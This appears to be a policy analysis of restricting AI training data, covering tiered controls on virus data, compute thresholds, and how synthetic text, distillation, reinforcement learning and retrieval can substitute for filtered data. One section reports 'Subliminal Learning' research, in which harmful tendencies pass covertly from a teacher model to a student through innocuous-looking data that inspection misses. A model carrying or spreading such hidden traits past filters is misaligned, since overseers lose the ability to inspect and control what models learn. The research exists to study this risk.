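Pannu, the law professor Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a common standard in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026). Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the researchers came from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford, Columbia and New York University, and that their proposal would treat some biological data like sensitive health records. Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the proposal, while Bloomfield and colleagues say more loosely that over 100 researchers at a conference endorsed data controls.

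The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what a model could learn from it. Bloomfield and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the *Science* article, suggest controls for each level.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology | Open, with optional monitoring |
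| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread between species or escape detection | Verified identity, with hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more contagious, more harmful or harder to treat | Approval of the intended use, with work in a secure environment |
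| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

The upper levels mostly cover functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does rather than just its sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that this data is particularly relevant to dangerous abilities, because a virus's behavior in the body is hard to predict from its genome alone.

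For BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system that holds the data. They would send code to the system, and only results that pass a safety check could leave. If someone trained a model there on the most hazardous data, its raw weights would have to stay inside. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, for medical records, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing examples don't involve large AI training runs. Some of the protections they propose are also immature. For BDL-3, they suggest, among other controls, confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from a system's administrators, but they warn that durably masking data this way during research may prove impossible.

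An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to companies as well as to scientists with government grants. A laboratory would classify its data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues included the deadline and the appeals because NIH committees can take months over requests for genetic data, and their decisions are hard or impossible to challenge. If Congress didn't act, the NIH could start by attaching similar rules to its grants.

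A more basic difficulty is knowing which data belongs in which level. The National Academies argue that nobody can tell in advance which particular data points to withhold so that a model can't predict, say, that a virus will become more harmful, but can still make useful predictions, such as whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. In their view, the main option is to exclude large swaths of data, which would hinder research.

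The BDL proposal partly avoids this problem because it controls who can use the data rather than banning training on it. But it still has to control the right data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, most of the risk could come from data in BDL-1, which has the lightest controls above the open tier, and the levels would need revision. They call for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure what changes.

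### The 2023 reporting threshold

A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, instead required developers to report to the government on their security and testing if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data".

The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 were both above the lower threshold. ESM3's took over 10²⁴ FLOP, and Evo 2's, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. But the open version of ESM3, which anyone can download, has only 1.4 billion parameters. One pass over its 771 billion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifteenth of the threshold.

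The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch AI cites Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP on data that included protein and gene databases. Most of the data was text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply. A developer could have added every known protein sequence to a large language model's training data and stayed exempt, as long as training used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

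The order also ignored which organisms the sequences came from. Removing viruses from Evo 2's training data would not have changed its developers' duty to report, while a small model trained entirely on BDL-4 data could have been exempt. The data levels would cover that small model because they apply however much compute the developer uses. But they wouldn't require developers to tell the government about a large model trained on open data, so the two approaches could be used together.

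Other parts of the order did deal with data. They required agencies to review the security risks of releasing federal data that could help someone make weapons, and commissioned a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, including the risks of pathogen data (Federal Register, 2023).

### The cost to medicine

The same data can help researchers prepare for an outbreak. EvolutionaryScale reports that a team from BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to detect high-risk variants of the COVID-19 virus, and that the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization named them. Strict limits on virus data could slow work like this or restrict it to the few groups with approval.

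Supporters of controls accept that withholding data has drawbacks. A 2026 report from RAND, a policy research organisation, recommends tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that governments could pair such access with large projects to produce the data that medicine needs. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave most data open and lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

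The exemption might come too late. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks how the levels would have worked early in that pandemic, when scientists were still learning about the virus. An exemption that depends on an official declaration would not help in the weeks before that declaration. A rule could avoid some of this delay by automatically exempting data on a new outbreak and letting the Board restore the controls later.

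### Data that is already public

Any new rule would come too late to restrict much of the data. People have downloaded Evo 2's training dataset more than 48,000 times. That dataset leaves out the viruses of most concern, but the excluded sequences came from public databases, and nobody can recall the existing copies.

For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, also favours managing access to the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years to train more powerful models. She says it is still unclear whether controls should cover only human pathogens or more of biology.

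How soon a rule on new data would matter depends on how fast the databases grow. GenBank, the US part of the main DNA collection, grew by 31 percent between 2022 and 2023. At that rate, half of its entries would be new in under three years. UniProtKB, which describes protein function in more detail, grew by 6.7 percent and would take almost eleven years. These rates cover all organisms, and functional data on viruses may grow faster as laboratories automate their experiments. But a rule on new data won't prevent a dangerous model if the old sequences are enough to train one.

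A rule that covers only new data must also apply to the right producers. Guerra points out that drug companies already keep much of their data private, so she is more concerned about open data from universities and research institutes. Grant conditions also have the most force at these institutions.

### Laboratories and copies abroad

The main DNA collection is already shared across three continents, and developers outside the US can train large models on public data. Epoch AI's largest example from 2023, a protein model trained with about six times the compute set as the US threshold, came from Tsinghua University and a Chinese company, neither of which a US rule would bind.

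According to the notes to their interview, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, Pannu and Bloomfield reply that most of the data in the higher levels comes from US laboratories. If so, the US could act alone and still keep much of the riskiest new data from spreading, at least for a while. But a foreign laboratory could repeat the experiments and publish the results, and one open copy would be enough to defeat the control. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

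## Allowing for substitutes for restricted data

Restricting training data limits what a model can do only if its developer can't get the same ability some other way. New measurements of viruses are hard to replace because someone has to run the experiments. Most text is much easier to replace. Another model can write it, a stronger model can supply worked answers, a computer can grade the model's own attempts at a problem, and a search engine can find documents after training has ended.

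### Text written by other models

Synthetic text for pretraining comes in two main forms. A model can rephrase an existing document, for example by turning a forum thread about tomato blight into an encyclopedia article, or it can write something new, such as a textbook chapter, from a short seed. Rephrasing produces a lot of text but few new facts. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the average web document was 1,243 tokens long and the average rephrased version was 708. At those lengths, rephrasing every document ten times would add 8.5 trillion synthetic tokens to 1.5 trillion tokens of human text.

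A rephrased version of a text can teach a model more than another pass over the original. The Chinese company Moonshot AI compared the two while preparing its Kimi K2 model in 2025. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, a model trained on ten passes over the original text scored 23.8 percent, while one trained on a single pass over ten rephrased versions scored 28.9 percent. A cap that counts only human-written text may therefore be even weaker than the earlier figures for repeated text suggest.

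*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares about 600 models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on natural text, synthetic text or a mixture. With plenty of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and models trained only on synthetic textbooks did worse on many kinds of writing. The web text was unfiltered, so part of the gain probably came from rephrasing bad pages into cleaner text, and a developer who already filters carefully would gain less.

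The model that writes the text doesn't have to be strong. That study used a model with 7 billion parameters, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that the quality of the rephrasing model doesn't predict how good its text is as training data. Restricting access to the most capable models therefore wouldn't stop developers from producing substitutes this way.

Some developers already rely heavily on synthetic text. Microsoft reported in 2024 that synthetic text made up 40 percent of the training mixture for its Phi-4 model, with rewritten web pages adding another 15 percent. The *BeyondWeb* method helped produce a 7-trillion-token training set for a commercial model from Arcee AI. Most leading companies don't publish how much of their training data is synthetic, and some may not know. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has acknowledged that web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written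 by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them on purpose.

Synthetic text may limit its own usefulness as a substitute, because models trained on the output of other models can get worse with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. Rare material disappears first. If one document in 1,000 mentions a certain plant and a model writes 1,000 new documents at the same rate, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions it. If none does, the next model never learns that the plant exists. The team trained a small language model on its predecessor's output, and after several generations the model produced repetitive nonsense.

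The team replaced most or all of the human text at each step, which few developers would do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, what happens if the old data stays in the corpus and each generation adds to it. For a simple statistical model, they could calculate the answer. If E is the first generation's error, then after n generations the error is

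replacing the data: E × n

keeping the data: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the error is 10 times E in the first case and 1.55 times E in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65 times E. Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* covers only one generation, and found signs of collapse with synthetic textbooks but not with rephrased text. The risk of collapse gives developers a reason to keep their human text, but regulators shouldn't count on it to enforce a cap.

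A cap on volume can account for synthetic text by counting every token a model trains on, whether a person or another model wrote it. But that count omits the data used to train the model that generated the text, which may be trillions of tokens that no cap covered. For a subject filter, the main danger is text a model generates from scratch, such as a textbook, because it can contain anything that model has learned.

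### Copying a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). With language models, the developer often just prompts the teacher for answers and trains the student on them. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones.

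The student model may need very few answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which writes out long chains of steps before answering, along with smaller models fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, including answers from R1. Less than two weeks later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* that 1,000 examples could improve a model substantially. They started with 59,000 problems, selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned a model on solutions written by Google's Gemini. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The table shows scores on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics contest for strong high-school students. All the models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

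| Model | Added training | AIME score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 |
| s1 | 1,000 answers from Gemini | 50.0 |
| s1, made to reason for longer | The same | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | Over 10,000 steps, no teacher | 47.0 |
| R1's distilled version | About 800,000 examples | 72.6 |

Training on all 59,000 problems gave a score of 53.3 percent, one more correct answer than training on the selected 1,000, while training on 1,000 problems picked at random gave 36.7 percent. The test has only 30 questions, so small differences could be due to chance, but the increase from 8 correct answers to 15 is probably real.

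A dataset this small would barely count toward any plausible cap on volume. Even at 10,000 tokens per answer, 1,000 answers come to 10 million tokens, less than a thousandth of one percent of a 1.5-trillion-token cap. However, the student models had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, from a corpus of up to 18 trillion tokens. The 1,000 examples mostly taught s1 to work through problems at length, and a model pretrained under a strict limit would have less knowledge to apply.

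Companies now collect teachers' answers in far larger numbers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 23 million for Moonshot over the same months, compared with 3.4 million in the earlier report. These are Anthropic's own attributions, and not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for engineering and research.

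Experts disagree about how much this copying achieves. Toner, who leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, says that public information doesn't show how important distillation is to Chinese developers, and considers it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She points out that it can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't copy a whole model. In contrast, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the "critical core" of six companies' development.

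The agencies' list of models they say DeepSeek copied to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than half a year after R1. They may have been thinking of later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the error makes the list weak support for a claim about what made R1 good. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and its findings are closer to Toner's. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that distillation has spread from research into ordinary industrial use in China, where it preserves selected skills in smaller models but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Chinese officials described it to their US counterparts as a standard technique.

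The most important claim for subject filters comes from Anthropic, which reports that in its own experiments, distilling a leading model can help a student reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, so outside researchers should check the result. It is plausible, though, because better reasoning helps with almost any subject. The implications for filtering depend on the student's pretraining data. If that data included biology, the copied reasoning may only have helped the student use it. An experiment with a student whose pretraining data excluded biology would show whether a filter still limits the student's abilities in that subject after distillation.

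A rule on distillation therefore has to require a record of which model was the teacher, because counting the examples reveals very little. Such records will often be incomplete. Anthropic reports that some resellers of access to US models save and sell their customers' conversations. A developer could buy these as training data without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI told Congress in February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved on to combining synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and further training on preferences, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. After that much processing, the text may carry no obvious trace of its source.

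### Traits carried by unrelated data

A regulator who can't identify the teacher model could still inspect its text for forbidden content. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that such inspection can miss traits that pass from teacher to student. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and about 60 percent of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed through number lists in the same way.

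The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student shared a starting model. The reason is easiest to see for small changes. Suppose both begin with the same parameters and the teacher's have since moved by Δ. The teacher's answer to any prompt then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how much each parameter affects the answer. One training step towards the teacher's answer moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own is

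Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. So the step never takes the student away from the teacher, and nothing in the calculation depends on what the prompt was about. If the student started from different parameters, its J would be different too, and the result would no longer follow.

The effect is fragile in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, an addition of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The trait transferred best at middling ranks and did not transfer when the researchers trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student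 model named the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 percent when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9 percent when they were missing.

Nief and colleagues could not check whether this explains the original results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. These experiments also mostly involved preferences or general tendencies, which are much simpler than a body of knowledge about viruses. Subliminal learning is a good reason to record whether a model shares its starting point with the model that generated its training data, but it is weak evidence that dangerous facts could get past a filter this way. A student pretrained from scratch, or one of a different size from its teacher, wouldn't normally share the teacher's starting point.

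### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Some problems have answers that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code that has to pass a test. A developer can train a model on them by reinforcement learning without any worked solutions. DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each problem several times and gives each attempt the score

(r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the correct ones. If all 16 fail, every attempt is equally bad and the model learns nothing from that problem.

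The method needs very little human data. Wang, Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that training a small Qwen model on a single mathematics problem raised its score on a standard test from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. One problem can't teach that much mathematics, so the model must have learned most of it earlier. The same year, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that rewarding another Qwen model at random raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards, which suggests that the Qwen models had learned something in pretraining that almost any further training would bring out.

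Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create abilities or only draws out those that a model gained in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will probably fail on one attempt, but has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and usually solved more problems in total. Distilled models, by contrast, solved problems that the original models couldn't.

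Lucky guesses explain part of this on some tests. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. But Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass. They also found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they checked by hand.

*ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create new skills. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, and the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. Board games also show that this is possible in principle. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human chess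 player by playing against itself, without studying human games.

The two findings are consistent if short training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, while long training on varied tasks can build new ones out of small successes. A strict data limit would then make new abilities slower to develop, since a model that never succeeds at a task gets no signal to learn from. The limit would work best where answers are hard to check. Checking a prediction about a virus takes a laboratory, while software can be tested by running it. A filter that removes information about hacking is therefore more vulnerable to this kind of training than one that removes biology.

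A cap that counted only human-written text would miss almost all the data used when a model trains on its own attempts at problems. Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems of 200 tokens each, and the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, each 10,000 tokens long. The problems contain 2 million tokens and the attempts contain 1.6 billion. Even if the attempts counted, they would use only about 0.1 percent of a 1.5 trillion token cap. A rule would therefore have to cover the tasks and the programs that mark the attempts, and take into account which subjects they train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) identifies a similar problem with compute thresholds, which governments designed when most progress came from larger pretraining runs.

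Reinforcement learning can also depend on distillation. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and says other companies use copied outputs to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. A declaration that listed only the text a student model imitated would omit these grades and tasks.

### Reading documents at the time of use

A model connected to a search tool can use new information without further training. A program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model predicts its answer from the whole prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts supplied this way, though the facts came in short summaries. In a harder test in 2024, Google researchers gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost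 no presence on the web. With all of this material in a single prompt, the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

The result suggests that a capable model may still be able to work in a subject that was excluded entirely from its training. Aycock, Stap and colleagues later found that, for the models they tested, nearly all of the benefit came from the book's translated sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. If other subjects are similar, a collection of worked examples would help a filtered model more than a theoretical textbook. A regulator deciding which documents to keep out of a search tool could start with collections of worked examples.

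Retrieval can also replace some of the text and parameters a model would otherwise need. In 2022, DeepMind reported that a model that could look things up in a database of 2 trillion tokens predicted text about as well as GPT-3, despite having a twenty-fifth as many parameters. A cap that counts only training tokens would not cover a database added after training. Drafters could extend the cap to databases that a developer supplies with a model, but they couldn't sensibly extend it to everything users might paste into a prompt. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict the model's search tool and keep logs. Once the weights are public, anyone can connect the model to any collection of documents.

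### Suppliers outside the rule

Supporters of data limits can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a model can't write a textbook on a subject that a filter kept out of its training data, so its synthetic text can't teach that subject to another model. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this reasoning but note that it applies only to models the rule covers. An unregulated model can supply the missing data, which they see as the main risk from synthetic text and an argument for international coordination.

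Substitute data could come from a foreign laboratory, but also from anyone with an open-weight model released before a rule took effect, since copies would remain on people's computers. A company might also have an unfiltered model, such as a special version for registered biologists. Refusals offer limited protection in that case because developers usually add them after pretraining. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that an earlier version of the same model could already have written dangerous training data. A subject filter would have to apply to the outputs of such models as well as to human documents.

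In a closed system, a chain of filtered models that learn from one another's text can add little beyond what they can work out from the original data. Reinforcement learning can add more, because each result from the program that checks a model's answers gives the model information about the world, or at least about the software, that was not in its training text.

A rule could require developers to trace synthetic text back to the model that wrote it (the teacher) and show that the teacher had met the same limit. This test is demanding but clear for a subject filter, and works badly for a volume cap. If the teacher's tokens counted towards the student's total, a small company that used a few hundred answers from a large open model would exceed a 1.5 trillion-token cap. If they didn't count, the rule would miss the 1,000 answers used to train s1. Where nobody can identify the teacher, a regulator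 could at least have the developer run the subject filter over the synthetic text, which should catch most explicit facts. The filter would not stop the student from learning to reason better in general, which, according to Anthropic, is how copied answers that don't mention biology can improve a student's ability in it.

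## Writing a rule on training data

Even a well-chosen limit can fail because of its wording. A drafter has to decide what the rule is for, whom it binds, which stages of training it covers, what it counts, where it sets the threshold and what happens when a developer crosses it. Each decision narrows the later ones, so it helps to make them in that order.

### What the rule is for

A purpose such as "reducing the risks of AI" is too broad to help the drafter choose between limits. If a government wants to keep models from helping people build biological weapons, the rule should name that subject, and a regulator can judge the rule by testing whether models trained under it have less knowledge of the subject. If the government mainly wants early warning of powerful new models, it needs reports but no cap. Slowing progress across the board would require a cap on volume, and that purpose is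 the hardest to achieve because developers can recover much of the lost performance with bigger models, repeated text and answers copied from other models.

A rule that requires developers to remove a subject from training data also has to define what the subject covers. Hausenloy and colleagues note that people can reasonably disagree about which material is harmful. A developer may want to remove racist text, for example, but a model that has never seen any may be bad at recognising it. They don't offer a universal definition and would rely on reporting and public oversight to make these choices public. That is enough for a reporting rule, but a developer can't follow a removal order without knowing which material it covers. A safety agency could publish a list of topics, with sample documents that fall inside and outside each one.

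### Whom to bind

Several parties handle data before it reaches a model. For example, a virologist publishes a paper, an organisation such as Common Crawl copies it, a vendor may sell it as part of a cleaned collection, and a developer trains a model on it. Hausenloy and colleagues propose five main measures for different points in this chain.

| Measure | Who has to act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
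| Canary tokens | Producers and developers | Producers put a unique string of characters in a dangerous document and register it with a regulator. Developers search for registered strings and drop any document that contains one. |
| Mandatory filtering | Developers and companies that process data | Remove harmful material, using criteria from a government safety agency, while auditors check the results |
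| Mandatory reporting | Developers and vendors | Disclose pretraining and post-training datasets to an auditor, including their sources, size and filtering |
| Data security | Developers and vendors | Protect datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, from theft and tampering |
| Customer checks | Vendors | Verify who is buying data and keep records of the sales |

They would start with canary tokens, which are cheap and would let regulators see how much restricted material ends up in training data. Reporting and customer checks would come next, and filtering and security would become compulsory only if necessary.

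Producers of training data are the hardest group to regulate, because anyone who writes a web page is one. A rule requiring canary tokens would cover only producers who publish dangerous material, but it would depend on developers being honest. Copies without the string would still get through, as would paraphrases written by another model. The register would also be an index of the most dangerous documents online, so a leak could do real harm.

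Customer checks work best for data that only vendors hold, such as worked answers that they pay experts to write, and have no effect on data that anyone can download. Hausenloy and colleagues would apply the checks to large sales or to certain types of data. A size threshold would miss an order as small as the 1,000 answers used to train s1, so a drafter should rely mainly on a list of sensitive types.

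Developers decide what a model trains on, so most rules will have to bind them. The drafter also has to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model counts as its developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a threshold based on the compute used for the modification. A rule that excludes a subject from training data needs a different test, because retraining the *Deep Ignorance* models on the missing biology required only two chips for 17 hours. The rule could bind anyone who trains a model on the excluded subject and then releases it, however little compute they use.

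EU law covers developers anywhere in the world if they place a model on the EU market. A data rule could do the same, but it would not cover a foreign group that trained a model for its own use.

### Which stages count

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run. It counts any later training by the same company as part of the same model, whether before or after release. A drafter could use this definition to make sure a rule covers post-training.

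Gupta and colleagues define data more broadly, as any information a model is exposed to during training or use. That definition suits a risk assessment, because a model can use a document that wasn't in its training data. But a cap on volume that used this definition would make the developer answerable for every file a user uploads. A workable compromise is to count only what the developer uses in training toward the cap, and to apply a subject filter to both that material and any database the developer supplies with the model. The rule should cover practice tasks as well as documents, or it may not apply to a program that trains a model to design proteins by scoring its attempts.

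### What to count

Policy documents often refer to models trained on "large" amounts of data without giving a number. Gupta and colleagues point out that this lets companies argue that they are exempt. They add that it is unclear what counts as a single data point, since the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer.

A tokenizer that keeps common words whole turns the sentence "Water the tomatoes" into three tokens. One that splits "tomatoes" into "tom" and "atoes" produces four, and one that treats every character as a token, including spaces, produces 18.

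Ordinary tokenizers differ less than this, but still enough to matter. A corpus of 6.6 trillion characters comes to 1.65 trillion tokens at four characters per token and 1.32 trillion at five. A developer over a cap of 1.5 trillion tokens could therefore comply by changing tokenizers, without removing any text. It could lower the count further by building a tokenizer that merges common phrases such as "as well as" into single tokens.

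A regulator can prevent this by naming one tokenizer for all official counts, whatever the developer uses in training. It could instead count bytes, the units in which computers store text. But neither method treats all languages equally. In UTF-8, the usual way of encoding text on the web, the English word "water" takes up five bytes, while the Georgian word for water, წყალი, takes up 15, though both have five letters. Tokenizers built mainly from English text also tend to split text in other languages into more tokens. To correct for this, a regulator could measure the size of the same documents in many languages and publish a conversion factor for each.

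Images need their own rule because the number of tokens in an image depends on its resolution. Many models cut a picture into small squares and treat each square as a token. With squares of 14 by 14 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels makes 256 tokens, and the same picture at 448 by 448 makes 1,024. A rule could count every image as a fixed number of tokens or set a separate limit for images.

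A single training run shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a developer makes three passes over 1.2 trillion tokens of human-written text, including 0.2 trillion tokens of duplicates. It also makes one pass over 0.4 trillion tokens of synthetic text, the best tenth of what its own model wrote, and one pass over 500 million images.

| What the rule counts | Total tokens |
|---|---|
| Human-written text without duplicates, counted once | 1.0 trillion |
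| Human-written text with duplicates, counted once | 1.2 trillion |
| The same, plus the synthetic text used in training | 1.6 trillion |
| The same, plus images at 256 tokens each | 1.7 trillion |
| The same, with all three passes over the human-written text | 4.1 trillion |
| The same, with images at 1,024 tokens each | 4.5 trillion |
| The same, plus the discarded synthetic text | 8.1 trillion |

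Under a cap of 1.5 trillion tokens, this run would be legal by the first two counts in the table and illegal by the other five.

A rule could count discarded text even though the model never trains on it. The European Commission does something similar when it adds up compute to decide whether a model belongs in the most powerful class. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to include the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. For a data cap, it is simpler to count every token the model processes in training, including repeats and synthetic text.

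When counting training compute, the Commission leaves out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because developers may not be able to tell this data from other public data. It also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation. These exemptions are reasonable for counting compute, but a drafter who copied them into a subject filter would exempt public synthetic data and distillation, which are the easiest ways to bring an excluded subject back.

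### Setting the threshold

The European Commission prefers to set thresholds in compute because compute combines model size and data volume in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. By the usual formula, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters after about 1.7 trillion. A compute threshold therefore lets small models train on more text than large ones, unlike a fixed cap on tokens.

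The guidelines also correct for breadth, but they judge it by what the model can do. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can only transcribe speech, it doesn't count as general-purpose. With this test, the regulator doesn't have to score the diversity of the training data, but it can be sure of the answer only after training.

Gupta and colleagues want regulators to assess a model and its data together. They hypothesize that a model's fluency depends mainly on its size, and its accuracy mainly on its data. Regulators would therefore plot how fluent and accurate a model is at each task, then decide whether the developer should shrink the model or remove some of its data. If a model was too good at identifying military targets in aerial photographs, for example, removing pictures of tanks from its data might reduce the risk more than halving its size.

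This could help a regulator choose the less burdensome remedy. But Gupta and colleagues were still developing the framework in 2024, and they acknowledge that fluency and accuracy partly depend on each other. The framework also relies on measurements of trained models, so a regulator would have to extrapolate from smaller models before a large training run. In the meantime, a law could require reports from developers above a compute threshold and apply a subject filter to smaller models too, since a small model trained on the right data can match a larger one on a single task.

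Any threshold the drafter picks will go out of date. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports that no model on the market had passed the US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP when the government chose it in 2023. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A data threshold would also catch more models as corpora grew, while better training methods would let models just below it do more. The EU lets the Commission change its compute threshold without a new law, while California's law requires only a yearly review. A data rule could let the regulator update the threshold and the official tokenizer but leave adding subjects to lawmakers.

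Developers also need to know how precise their count must be. The European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30 percent and expects a first estimate before the large pretraining run starts. A developer can count a finished corpus much more precisely, so a margin of a few percent would be enough for pretraining text. Reinforcement learning needs a wider margin because nobody knows in advance how long the model's attempts will be.

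### What crossing the threshold triggers

If a threshold is only loosely related to the danger, the consequence of crossing it should be mild. For example, a harmless translation model might exceed a threshold based on token count. If the law only requires a report, the developer has to file some unnecessary paperwork, but a prohibition would end the project.

Caputo suggests requiring companies to tell the government if they plan to train on more than a set amount of data, or on especially sensitive kinds, and testing the resulting models. Models specialised for biological research might face stricter requirements. He also describes a form of licensing, in which a government or private body holds the most sensitive data and lets only vetted researchers use it, ideally with some way to trace leaks.

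Caputo doubts that data will be the main obstacle to further progress in AI, especially as synthetic data improves. He argues that data rules could still matter if some dangerous abilities turn out to depend on specialised data. New laboratory measurements of viruses fit that condition better than ordinary web text does.

A law that requires developers to filter out a subject could also require checks of the filter and tests of the finished model. People with a legitimate need for the removed material could apply for a licence. An outright ban on training with certain data makes sense only if the list of banned data is short and exact, since a developer who misjudges a vague list could lose a model that cost millions to train.

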